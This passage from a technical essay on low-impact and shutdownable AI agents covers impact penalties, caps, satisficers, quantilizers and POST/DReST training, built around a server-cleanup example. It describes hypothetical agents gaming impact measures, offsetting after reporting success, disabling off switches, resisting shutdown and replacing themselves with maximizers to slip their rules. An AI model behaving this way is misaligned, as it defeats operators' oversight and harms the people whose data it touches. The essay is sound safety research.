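On the server, I(x) is the number of files deleted and t is 100 GB. As before, the agent moves the colleague's archive (option D), which deletes nothing and does 60 units of harm. Every other acceptable option deletes at least 90 files. If someone protects the archive, ruling out D, the agent deletes old logs and does 1 unit of harm. Several calculations below leave out D because they show problems that would remain even if the measure counted the harm from moving the archive.

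### Thresholds, penalties and caps

A designer can also give the agent a penalty, so that it maximizes u(x) − λI(x), or a cap, so that it maximizes u(x) subject to I(x) ≤ k. A lexicographic agent takes the option with the lowest impact and uses value only to break ties.

| Form | What the designer needs to know | Choice on the server | Choice without D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least impact with at least 100 GB | How much value is enough | D | B |
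| Penalty of 0.1 GB per file | How much value one unit of impact is worth | D | E |
| Cap of 1,000 files | How much impact is tolerable | D | E |
| Impact first, then value | That impact always matters more | D | G |

All four agents choose D, so changing the form doesn't make up for a bad measure. Without D, the lexicographic agent deletes its own duplicates and frees only 80 GB, or does nothing if that is also an option.

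An option that maximizes the penalized score is also the least-impact choice for some threshold. Suppose x maximizes u − λI for some positive λ. Any option with at least as much value and less impact would score higher than x, so x has the least impact of the options that meet a threshold of u(x). The weight λ is the exchange rate between value and impact, here the number of gigabytes that must be gained to justify deleting one more file.

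| λ (GB per file) | Choice without D | Thresholds that give the same choice |
|---:|---|---|
| Above 4 | Nothing | 0 GB |
| 0.36 to 4 | G | Up to 80 GB |
| 0.14 to 0.36 | B | 80 to 105 GB |
| 0.058 to 0.14 | E | 110 to 120 GB |
| 0.0067 to 0.058 | C | 120 to 400 GB |
| Below 0.0067 | F | 400 to 900 GB |

The correspondence fails for option A, clearing old build files. An agent with a threshold of 108 GB chooses A, but no value of λ would lead an agent to choose it. Going from B to A gains 5 GB for 60 more files, and going from A to E gains 10 GB for 50 more. Any λ that makes A better than B therefore also makes E better than A.

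Randomizing closes such gaps, but the agent can then miss its target in some runs. If it only has to free 100 GB on average, its best policy without D is to delete old logs 80% of the time and its own duplicates 20% of the time. This deletes 76 files on average instead of 90, and the agent fails to free 100 GB in one run out of five. At λ = 0.357 the two options tie, but λ doesn't determine how often the agent should choose each. A designer who needs 100 GB freed every time has to require it in each run rather than on average.

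Bienstock and Sisson (2026), in *De-risking solutions to optimization problems*, also find that putting a weight on impact corresponds only partly to capping it, and only for exactly optimal solutions. They study logistics plans, where "impact" means a risky concentration of goods. In one shipping plan, the ten largest of more than 10,000 possible activities carried about 40% of the goods by weight. They advise against caps because a small change in the cap can sharply change the best plan, and a cap that is too low may leave no feasible plan. They also consider minimizing impact within a cost limit, but expect this to be hard to compute and possibly too conservative.

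Their own method uses a weight to look for a plan that has much less impact than the lowest-cost plan and only slightly higher cost. With one choice of settings, it either finds a plan with at most half the impact of the lowest-cost plan for at most 10% more cost, or proves that no plan cuts the impact to a quarter for 5% more cost. This is useful when the lowest-cost plan is a reasonable place to start, but in the server example the starting point is wiping the disk.

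A penalty can also weigh each step separately, which a threshold on the whole task may not allow. Tercan and Prabhu describe a maze with four rows of bad tiles, some worse than others, where avoiding any row takes two extra steps. A sensible agent would go around the worst rows and walk through the rest. Neither of the thresholding methods they examine can produce this policy, but a penalty can, if it makes two extra steps better than crossing one of the worst rows but worse than crossing a milder one.

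### When impact comes first

The lexicographic form suits outcomes that nobody would accept in return for any benefit. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, assume an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a plan worse than every safe plan. They prove that an agent with this preference, if its preferences are otherwise consistent, first compares plans by their probability of safety and considers expected reward only when those probabilities are equal.

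In one example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent has to reach a target near an unsafe region. The lexicographic agent takes a longer path that stays outside the region, while an agent with a penalty cuts through it. An agent with a cap on risk takes the safe path only if the cap is zero. They also show that, under a mild condition on discounting, a lexicographic agent always has a best policy that needs no randomness and works from every starting state. Agents with a cap may have neither advantage.

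Setting λ to infinity isn't a substitute, because every option with any impact would then get the same score, minus infinity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the same problem for an infinite weight on obeying a shutdown instruction and proposes a lexicographic ordering instead.

But a path can have exactly zero risk, whereas useful work nearly always changes something. A lexicographic ordering is therefore a poor fit for impact in general, though it may suit a short list of forbidden effects. Shakerinava and colleagues say that objectives that can't be traded off may be less common in practice.

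### How to measure impact

Most impact measures compare the results of the agent's actions with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The designer has to choose the baseline and how to measure the difference from it, as well as a weight if the measure is used as a penalty. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) writes the general form of the penalized objective as the task reward minus λ times the deviation from the baseline, where λ is the weight.

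**Low impact.** Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. To make this a real possibility, the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through and ¬X the event that it doesn't. The designer picks a very large number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. Each combination V of their values describes a possible world, and one version of the penalty is

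R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Comparing probabilities prevents the AI from being blamed for accidents. For example, if the AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter who then decides a very close election, the effect is large, but nobody could have predicted its direction.

Suppose the only variable is whether the server runs tomorrow, with a probability of 0.99 if the agent stays off. Deleting old logs lowers this to 0.98, so R is 0.01. Wiping the disk lowers it to 0, so R is 0.99. Taking the maximum becomes a weakness when there are more variables. If the designer adds two fair coin tosses, wiping the disk scores 0.25, while rigging both tosses and leaving the disk alone scores 0.74. Half the sum of the differences would rank the two correctly, at 0.99 and 0.75. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work.

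**Relative reachability.** Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many states the agent makes harder to reach. Let r(s; y) be how easily the agent can get from state s to state y, from 0 for impossible to 1. If s is the current state, s′ the baseline state and |𝒮| the number of states, the penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/|𝒮|) Σ max(r(s′; y) − r(s; y), 0), summed over all states y

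Two vases that can break but not be repaired have four possible states. With both intact, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks one, it can reach only two, and the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

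This advantage shrinks as the damage grows. The penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 2^(−k), so the first vase adds 1/2 and the tenth adds about 1/1000. If nobody could restore deleted files, the penalties for deleting 90 logs and for wiping all 80,000 files would differ by less than 10^−27. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, and learning these weights from human feedback.

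**Attainable utility preservation.** Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalize any change in how well it could achieve them. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most it could achieve on goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward for the task becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

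Suppose the auxiliary goals on the server are to serve users' files, restore from backup and read the archive, and each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Moving the archive lowers the value of the archive goal to 4, for a scaled penalty of 6/30 = 0.2. Deleting the backups lowers the value of the backup goal to 0, for a penalty of 10/30 = 0.33. Deleting old logs changes none of the three values, so it has no penalty and the agent prefers it. But if no auxiliary goal involves the archive, moving it has no penalty either.

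The formula penalizes gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve goals. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. But the formula also penalizes improvements that people would welcome.

### From small grids to language-model agents

The early tests used grids with a handful of objects. Turner and colleagues used five grids, four of them from earlier work, in which the agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable an off switch, put a rescued vase back in danger or block a moving pallet. The full method, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, avoided the side effect in all five grids, while an ordinary learning agent avoided it in two. In the crate grid, as few as five random goals were enough. This is encouraging, but it depends on the grids being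 small, because a crate stuck in a corner affects almost any goal there.

When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal. Reaching it earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, which made every auxiliary goal worth zero. The scaled penalty was then exactly 1, leaving a negative total of 1 − λ.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the idea to agents that see only part of the state. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies it to language-model agents and replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action.

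They don't ask the designer for λ either. The designer sets a tolerable rate of violations α, and after each step the agent updates

λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α)

where ℓ is the loss just observed and η the step size. They tested this on text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which people have labelled unethical actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them, each for a different ethical concern. In one game, ten runs of 100 steps gave these averages:

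| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always the action with fewest violations | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The rewards varied a lot between runs, so small differences in reward mean little, but violations clearly fell. In a second test, on changes to software, the rate also stayed fairly close to its target.

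The update can't guarantee that the agent never does something disastrous. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and each safe step lowers it by 0.005, so after 19 safe steps the agent is as permissive as it was before the violation. Overman and Bayati say that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It also needs someone to detect each violation and a default action that is known to be safe.

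Other recent work measures how often language-model agents cause side effects, but doesn't add a penalty to reduce them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted every change the user hadn't authorized. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer might also comment on an internal ticket. Unauthorized changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of successful ones. Many came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

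A model's success at the task was a poor predictor of its restraint. GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 88.1% of runs and made unauthorized changes in 7.5%, while DeepSeek V3.2 reached it in 87.6% and made unauthorized changes in 23.9%. The benchmark measures whether changes were authorized, not how much harm they did.

### Least side effects within a slack

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, let the agent give up a limited amount of performance to avoid side effects. If V* is the best expected reward for the task and V(π) the expected reward of policy π, the agent solves

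minimize the side-effect penalty of π subject to V* − V(π) ≤ δ

where δ is the slack. To find the smallest δ that avoids all side effects, the designer solves the task twice, once normally and once with every harmful action forbidden, and takes the difference in reward. If the second version has no solution, the side effects are unavoidable and the user has to choose the slack.

In Saisubramanian and colleagues' driving task, crossing a cell costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle adds a side-effect penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. On a 20-cell route with puddles in three cells, driving fast throughout costs 20 and slowing down for the puddles costs 23. The required slack is therefore 3, or 15% of the cost of driving fast throughout. In the experiments, which used 15-by-15 grids, the required slack was also typically within 15%. When the researchers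 gave the agent between 40% and 100% of the required slack, the penalty tended to fall as the slack grew, while the task cost hardly changed.

The agent has to learn about side effects from feedback. About 500 random questions to a simulated person were enough to greatly reduce side effects, if the person gave exact penalties or rejected every action with a side effect. Demonstrations were less reliable, because they gave no information about places the demonstrator never visited. The agent also learned less well when its description of its surroundings left out the puddles and pedestrians. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to agents that cause side effects together.

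Slack works well in driving because the fastest route and a careful one score almost the same. On the server, the difference between wiping the disk and the best harmless option is 780 GB, or 87% of the maximum. A slack that large leaves C, D, E and F available. The agent then asks the owners (E) if it has learned the true harm, but moves the archive if it measures harm by counting deleted files. Saisubramanian and colleagues intend the method for side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, and that appear immediately.

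When side effects are unavoidable, one proposal is to change the environment instead. For example, someone might remove a rug before a robot pushes a box across the floor. A designer could likewise make backups read-only before the agent starts.

### What the measure leaves out

The agent on the server moves the archive because the measure counts only deletions. Counting moved files as well would fix this if the archive holds more than 90 files, since deleting old logs would then have the lowest score. But the agent could also free 400 GB by emptying the backup files, which involves no deleted or moved files. Each correction removes one gap in the measure, and the agent then picks the option that scores lowest given the gaps that remain.

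Armstrong and Levinstein's answer is to use so many variables that a powerful AI can't do anything drastic without disturbing some of them. This makes large changes harder to hide, but it does little to protect the archive, whose loss matters to one person and might not affect any of the chosen variables. They also warn that people keep patching a design only until they can't think of further problems, which may be before it is safe.

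Auxiliary goals have a similar gap if they describe only what the agent can do, since the agent may never need the archive. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* that the penalty has to explicitly include effects on other people. On the server, this means adding the colleague's ability to read the archive as a goal. Even then, the agent has to know that the disk is unreliable. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* points out that a plan can have side effects that an inaccurate model of the world doesn't predict.

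Counting unauthorized changes, as the office benchmark does, is a simpler way to close this gap. If the agent may delete build files, logs and whatever the owners release, then A, B and E score zero and every harmful option scores above zero. Someone has to write the list of permitted changes, but it is shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong. The harmless options tie at zero, the lowest possible score, so a stranger plan cannot beat them.

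### Baselines, interference and offsetting

A bad baseline can lead an agent to make changes it otherwise wouldn't. Krakovna and colleagues compared baselines in two small worlds with conveyor belts. In one, a dish of sushi moves towards a person who will eat it, and the agent should leave the dish alone. In the other, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks.

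| Baseline | Takes the sushi away | Puts the vase back |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Yes | No |
| The agent never acts | No | Yes |
| The agent skips only its latest action | No | No |

These are the results for relative reachability when states that take longer to reach count for less.

**Interference** occurs when the baseline is the starting state, because the agent is then penalized for any permanent change, even one that someone else causes. To avoid this penalty, the agent on the server might switch off a colleague's nightly job that deletes expired data. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acts removes this incentive, since the job would run there too. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes the same problem when an agent is rewarded for keeping future tasks possible. It proposes ignoring future tasks that would have become impossible anyway,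 and shows that this prevents interference when events are deterministic.

**Offsetting** occurs with the second baseline. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it exists. The agent collects its reward for saving the vase, then puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, if the server would have run out of space and stopped on Friday, an agent could free 100 GB, report success, and then fill the space with junk.

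Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, because the agent is penalized for each change only once. It can also remove an incentive that people want, such as the incentive to restart the server after taking it offline to clean it. Restarting the server counts as another change, while leaving it offline does not, so the designer has to include the restart in the task.

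An agent using this baseline also misses delayed effects unless it looks ahead. Suppose an agent can disable its off switch just before a shutdown. Disabling it changes the value of staying on by only 1 when compared over one step, but by 250 when compared with actually being off, given the discount Turner and colleagues used. Their agent avoided disabling the switch only when it simulated several further steps of doing nothing after each choice.

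Doing nothing is not always safe either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If the agent's impact is measured against that crash, spilling coffee in the car brings no extra penalty. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a designer has to define such a default separately for each task.

### Success probabilities near 1

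A demand for near-certain success can force a cautious agent into drastic options. Suppose the space each option frees varies around the figure in the table with a standard deviation of 20 GB. Without D, the agent that deletes the fewest files chooses as follows:

| Required chance of freeing 100 GB | Option taken | Files deleted | True harm |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | B | 90 | 1 |
| 65% | A | 150 | 0 |
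| 80% | E | 200 | 0 |
| 90% | C | 5,000 | 100 |

The number of files deleted rises by a factor of 25 between 80% and 90%. An agent that maximizes the probability of success first and reduces its impact afterwards does even worse. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) gives algorithms for this order of priorities, with time or cost as the second objective. On the server, deleting the backups fails with a probability below 10^−50, but the agent wipes the disk because that is even less likely to fail.

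Armstrong and Levinstein recommend a task value with an upper limit that the agent can easily come close to reaching. This works if the agent has a modest way to become more certain of success. For example, an agent that may combine options can delete both old logs and its own duplicates, which frees 185 GB on average. If the variations are independent, the chance of freeing at least 100 GB is 99.9%. The agent deletes 110 files and does 1 unit of harm. A designer should therefore let the agent combine small steps before demanding a high probability of success, and should never demand certainty.

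Checking can use up resources in the same way. If each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, going from 90% to 99.9999% confidence takes five checks, but certainty would take infinitely many. An impact measure that counts only deleted files leaves out the machines an agent uses for checking, so it gives the agent no reason to use fewer of them.

### Setting λ or a cap

One can set a penalty by starting with a λ so high that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that one step may take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. On the server, a step can skip the useful range of λ, from 0.058 to 0.36, even without D. The agent does nothing at λ = 5, frees only 80 GB at 0.5, and deletes the backups at 0.05.

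There may also be no useful range, since news that an AI did something could alone change the world. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest exempting the AI's intended output, such as a message with its advice, from the penalty. This lets the AI be useful, but the penalty no longer protects anyone from what the message says.

A cap is safer when the agent doesn't go on to minimize impact or maximize value. In the full server example, suppose the agent draws from ordinary behaviour until an option frees at least 100 GB and stays under the cap:

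| Cap on files deleted | Options left | Pressure (bits) | Expected harm |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| None | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.32 | 11.4 |
| 10,000 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.33 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | A, B, D, E | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| 100 | B, D | 1.92 | 4.3 |
| 50 | D | 6.06 | 60 |

A loose cap on measured impact removes the options that are correctly scored as drastic. Tightening the cap removes harmless options too, until the only one left is the option whose impact the measure underestimates. A designer can start with a cap that ordinary work easily meets, and tighten it only after people have examined the options that would remain, beginning with plans that achieve a great deal with a measured impact of zero.

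The cap should cover the whole deployment, like the risk budget for repeated decisions. With a cap of 1,000 files per run, 80 runs could delete as many files as wiping the disk. Armstrong and Levinstein raise the same concern about many low-impact AIs whose separate decisions add up to a large change. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but call this a patch for one problem. On the server, it is simpler to keep a shared count of deleted files, and the agents can stop and report when the count reaches the limit.

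## Whether an agent would keep its selection rule

An agent that can edit its own code, or build and start another agent, can replace its selection rule. The agent is reflectively stable if it would keep the rule it has. A maximizer is usually stable, because a successor that maximizes less would achieve less on average, but a satisficing agent usually isn't, because becoming a maximizer can be one of the options that reach its threshold.

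### Becoming a maximizer to reach the threshold

Armstrong made this argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). The agent in the post values paperclips in proportion to their number and has a threshold of 9 expected paperclips, so it is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Armstrong compares two worlds that differ only in what kind of agent exists:

E[U | an agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U | an agent satisfices U]

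A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected value, while a satisficing agent sometimes takes a lower one. A satisficing agent that has a strategy for reaching its threshold can therefore also reach it by rewriting itself as a maximizer and letting the maximizer work out the strategy. Armstrong argues that rewriting itself is easier if the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple.

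Armstrong mentions that the inequality can fail if other agents penalize maximizers for being maximizers, for instance if operators switch off any they find. A commenter objected that a satisficing agent can be more cautious and turn down favourable gambles. Armstrong replied that turning them down lowers the agent's expected value.

The inequality shows that rewriting is acceptable whenever the original strategy is, but not that the agent would choose rewriting. That requires a second criterion, which Armstrong's argument introduces with the word "easier". The argument is therefore strongest against an agent that picks the acceptable option requiring the least effort.

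### The game show

A commenter called BruceyB found a case where the threshold alone forces the change. Sally, a satisficing agent with a target of 9 expected paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

Sally knows that after winning the toss she would accept the 9 paperclips, because they meet her target. Before the toss, her prospects are

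- as a satisficing agent: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5
- as a maximizer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Staying as she is misses the target and becoming a maximizer meets it, so she rewrites herself.

The example assumes that Sally takes the first acceptable offer. If she chose at random between 9 and 10, she would expect 8.75, which still isn't enough. The result also depends on her target. If it is 8.5 or less, she has no need to change, and if it is above 9, even becoming a maximizer isn't enough. She could also get 9 by raising her threshold to 10 or adding a rule to refuse the first offer. The example shows that a satisficing agent can have a reason to change its rule, but becoming a maximizer is only one of the changes that would work.

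**An agent that is already satisfied** has no reason to change, as one commenter pointed out. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would meet the threshold, while staying the same might not. This is true of Sally, but not of an agent that already has an adequate plan. Requiring the agent to stay above its threshold forever doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong expects such an agent to blind itself or switch itself off once it is satisfied, so that no bad news can lower its expectations.

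**A bounded utility function** removes the agent's incentive to rewrite itself. Armstrong's agent compares the expected number of paperclips with 9, so it would accept a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, an average of 10. Another commenter preferred to cap the number of paperclips before taking the average, which makes the same gamble almost worthless. With this cap, Sally expects 8.5 whether or not she rewrites herself, since a tenth paperclip adds nothing. But such an agent already maximizes the capped number, and Armstrong notes that it may count its paperclips obsessively to be sure it has enough.

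An agent that chooses a whole strategy in advance has no need to rewrite its selection rule. Sally would compare "accept the 9" with "refuse the 9" before the toss, find that only the second reaches her target, and stick to it. Armstrong concluded that such an agent would often behave like a maximizer anyway. A commenter replied that it stays closer to the original agent, because the original tie-breaking rule still applies when several strategies pass. The agent has to act like a maximizer only when nothing less will reach its target. With a target of 8.5, for example, both of Sally's strategies pass, and her selection rule decides between them.

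### Wanting to change and not minding

Most satisficing agents will rarely be in Sally's position, because their thresholds are easy to reach. They have no reason to become maximizers or to avoid becoming them. In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong explains why a maximizer doesn't share this indifference. It picks whichever policy has the higher expected value, so it can't choose one with a lower expected value just because it is good enough. A satisficing agent may make the same choice as a maximizer, because the policy with the higher expected value meets its threshold whenever the other one does.

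This makes chance changes hard to undo. Suppose the agent on the server has an eighth option, H, which replaces it with a maximizer. The replacement takes one command, and the maximizer then wipes the disk with two more, so H frees 900 GB. An agent that chooses uniformly among the seven acceptable options picks H one time in seven. After ten decisions, there is a 79% chance that it has become a maximizer, and the maximizer has no reason to change back.

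The odds also depend on how successors are counted. If the list includes ten kinds of maximizer that differ only in their search method, the chance of choosing a maximizer in a single decision rises to 10/16, or 62.5%.

### How stable each rule is

Suppose people choose H one time in 1,000, and take that probability from G so that the base distribution still adds up to 1. If the agent breaks exact ties by tossing a coin, the rules compare as follows:

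| Selection rule | Chance of choosing H |
|---|---:|
| First found, most common practice first | 0% |
| Uniform choice | 14.3% |
| Fewest commands, counting only the agent's own | 50% |
| Fewest commands, including the successor's | 0% |
| Fewest files deleted, counting only the agent's own | 50% |
| Fewest files deleted, including the successor's | 0% |
| Ordinary behaviour, keeping what passes | 0.12% |
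| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 10% |

**First found** is stable as long as another option passes before the proposer suggests rewriting the rule. This is likely when ordinary options are adequate, and less likely on hard tasks, where the agent rejects one proposal after another. If the proposer often suggests starting other agents, the rule is unstable even on easy tasks.

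Whether an agent that picks the option requiring **least effort** would keep its rule depends on how much effort rewriting the rule takes. As with building any helper, it takes little unless the successor's work is counted too. Counting that work rules out H here, but wouldn't where a maximizer would finish the job in fewer steps than the agent.

Whether an agent would keep the **least impact** rule depends on whether its impact measure covers what successors do. An agent that counts only its own deletions gives H, replacing itself, the same perfect score as moving the colleague's archive, because neither deletes any files. The measure also has to cover later tasks, since a successor may do the present job harmlessly and keep running afterward.

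A quantilizer is more stable because its choices are tied to a base distribution. MIRI accepts that maximizing can be an effective way to satisfice, but notes that it isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If handing over to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer will tend to avoid it, even though the maximizer would score higher. It can still hand over sometimes, but at most 1/q times as often as people do. Over 100 decisions, an agent that draws from ordinary behaviour until an option passes would have a 12% chance of choosing H at least once. A base distribution learned from coding agents that routinely start helpers would give much less protection.

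The designer doesn't have to rely on any of these rules alone. On the server, the designer can keep the selection rule in a file the agent can't edit, and require a person's approval before the agent starts another agent. These measures remove H from the list, provided the agent can't find another way to do the same thing.

### A satisficing agent with an upper limit

Since a maximizer always passes a lower limit, one remedy is to add an upper one. Armstrong (2017), in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, calls the result a doubly bounded satisficer. It has two limits, t₁ < t₂, and acts so that

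t₁ ≤ E[U] ≤ t₂

Becoming a maximizer might push the expected value above t₂, so the agent doesn't generally do that. (The aspiration-based agents of Dima and colleagues also aim an expected total at a target range.)

To show how the agent behaves, Armstrong has it learn two numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 and then choose which one to receive. If the target is a narrow range around 1/2, choosing at random works. If the target is around 2/3, the agent has to take the higher number nearly every time, so it acts like a maximizer after all. In a third case, it takes the higher number when both are above 1/2 and otherwise chooses at random. The expected value is

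¼ × 5/6 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 25/48

The post gives 19/48 because it uses 1/3 instead of 5/6 for the higher of two numbers above 1/2. The error doesn't affect Armstrong's point that this policy maximizes no natural utility function.

*Agents that don't become maximisers* gives a sharper example. Three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, the agent wants an expected value between 4 and 6, and one action is removed at random before it chooses. The agent could commit in advance to taking 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. These choices are circular, but they average (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5. Every non-random policy that ranks the actions consistently differs from a circular one in one choice, which moves the average by at least 5/3 and out of the range. So no maximizer could replace this agent and meet its target.

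An agent that avoids one kind of successor can still be unstable. If the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11, the agent fails whenever chance leaves it with only 0 and 4, so it has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand. In the comments, Armstrong called the design "highly unstable" and expected it to turn into something else quickly. The agent may also prefer to avoid information. If it wants its confidence in a claim to stay between 40% and 60%, and a video would show whether the claim is true, it does better by not watching.

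The upper limit doesn't rule out extreme actions either, because the agent can mix them with deliberate inefficiency, as aspiration-based agents can. Armstrong conceded that the design "isn't really any better" than ordinary satisficing in this respect.

### Thornley's random choice between lifespans

A different proposal uses random choice to stop agents from resisting shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes that an agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent from start to shutdown. On Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

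An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between two certain lengths of time before shutdown. Whatever it does, people might shut it down early or late, and its actions only change the odds. With some further assumptions, he proves that such an agent never gives anything up merely to shift those odds, a property he calls neutrality.

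In Thornley's example, an agent that makes paperclips can allow or resist an early shutdown:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

A maximizer resists shutdown, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the two options separately for each length. Resisting yields one fewer paperclip at each length, so the agent always allows shutdown. If resisting didn't reduce the number of paperclips, neutrality alone wouldn't rule it out.

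A satisficing agent ignores differences in value above a threshold, whereas Thornley's agent chooses at random between trajectory lengths, however large the difference in value, and then takes the best trajectory it can find of that length. If Thornley's agent were running on the server and had to choose between shutting down after 10 commands and after 60, it would pick one at random and then wipe the disk, because that takes two commands and frees the most space either way. A satisficing agent can have a reason to resist shutdown, because if an early shutdown leaves time to free only 80 GB, staying on is the only option that meets the threshold.

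### Whether the missing preferences would last

The kind of agent Thornley describes has incomplete preferences, meaning that improving one of two options it doesn't rank needn't make the agent prefer that option. In Thornley's ice cream example, someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

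Suppose someone prefers mint with chips to plain mint but doesn't rank either against pistachio. They could swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can do strictly better, even by its original preferences, if it makes a contract, commits itself in advance or rewrites itself to have more complete preferences. If they are right, Thornley's agents have a reason to remove the gaps in their preferences that keep them from resisting shutdown.

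Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Once it has given up the mint with chips, it refuses plain mint. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices affect present ones in this way, but Thornley replies that a designer only needs the agent to be able to do it.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal rule for choosing among plans. The agent considers the plans that are still acceptable and picks any that wasn't previously worse than another of them. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule avoids sure losses even if its preferences are incomplete.

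The rule might still make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. After giving up the chips, the ice cream eater always keeps the pistachio when someone offers plain mint, which looks like a preference. Petersen calls this worry trammelling. He replies by comparing the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay and water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still chose the direction arbitrarily.

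This is convincing when the agent knows what choices lie ahead. For choices it didn't foresee, Petersen proves a weaker result, limited to cases without chance events: some sets of options always remain unranked, and the number of mutually unranked options limits how many gaps can close. Wentworth and Lorell's general claim therefore looks too strong. But the result doesn't guarantee that the gap between early and late shutdown survives, so a designer still has to test whether it does.

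### Training agents to choose lengths at random

The training method, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), has the agent repeat the same task many times without remembering its earlier choices. Each reward depends on how well the agent did compared with the best possible result for the trajectory length it chose, and is smaller if the agent has often chosen that length before. The agent does best by varying the length, and since it can't remember its earlier choices, it has to do so at random.

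Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* with simple agents that moved around a grid. The agents learned both to pursue their goal and to vary the length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural-network agents and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. On new grids, the DReST agents collected about 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for agents with ordinary rewards. The researchers suspect that randomness kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

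The language models had to choose when to shut down and how well to do a task. In one training question, stopping after 50,000 steps allowed a score of 5 or 3, and stopping after 100,000 steps allowed 9 or 7. The reward favoured choosing the 5 and the 9 equally often. The neutrality test used questions unlike any in training. In one, a model faced a 65% chance of early shutdown and would score 3 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late. It could spend time on a script that cut the chance of early shutdown to 25% but lowered the scores to 1 and 7. The script would raise the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral model would decline it.

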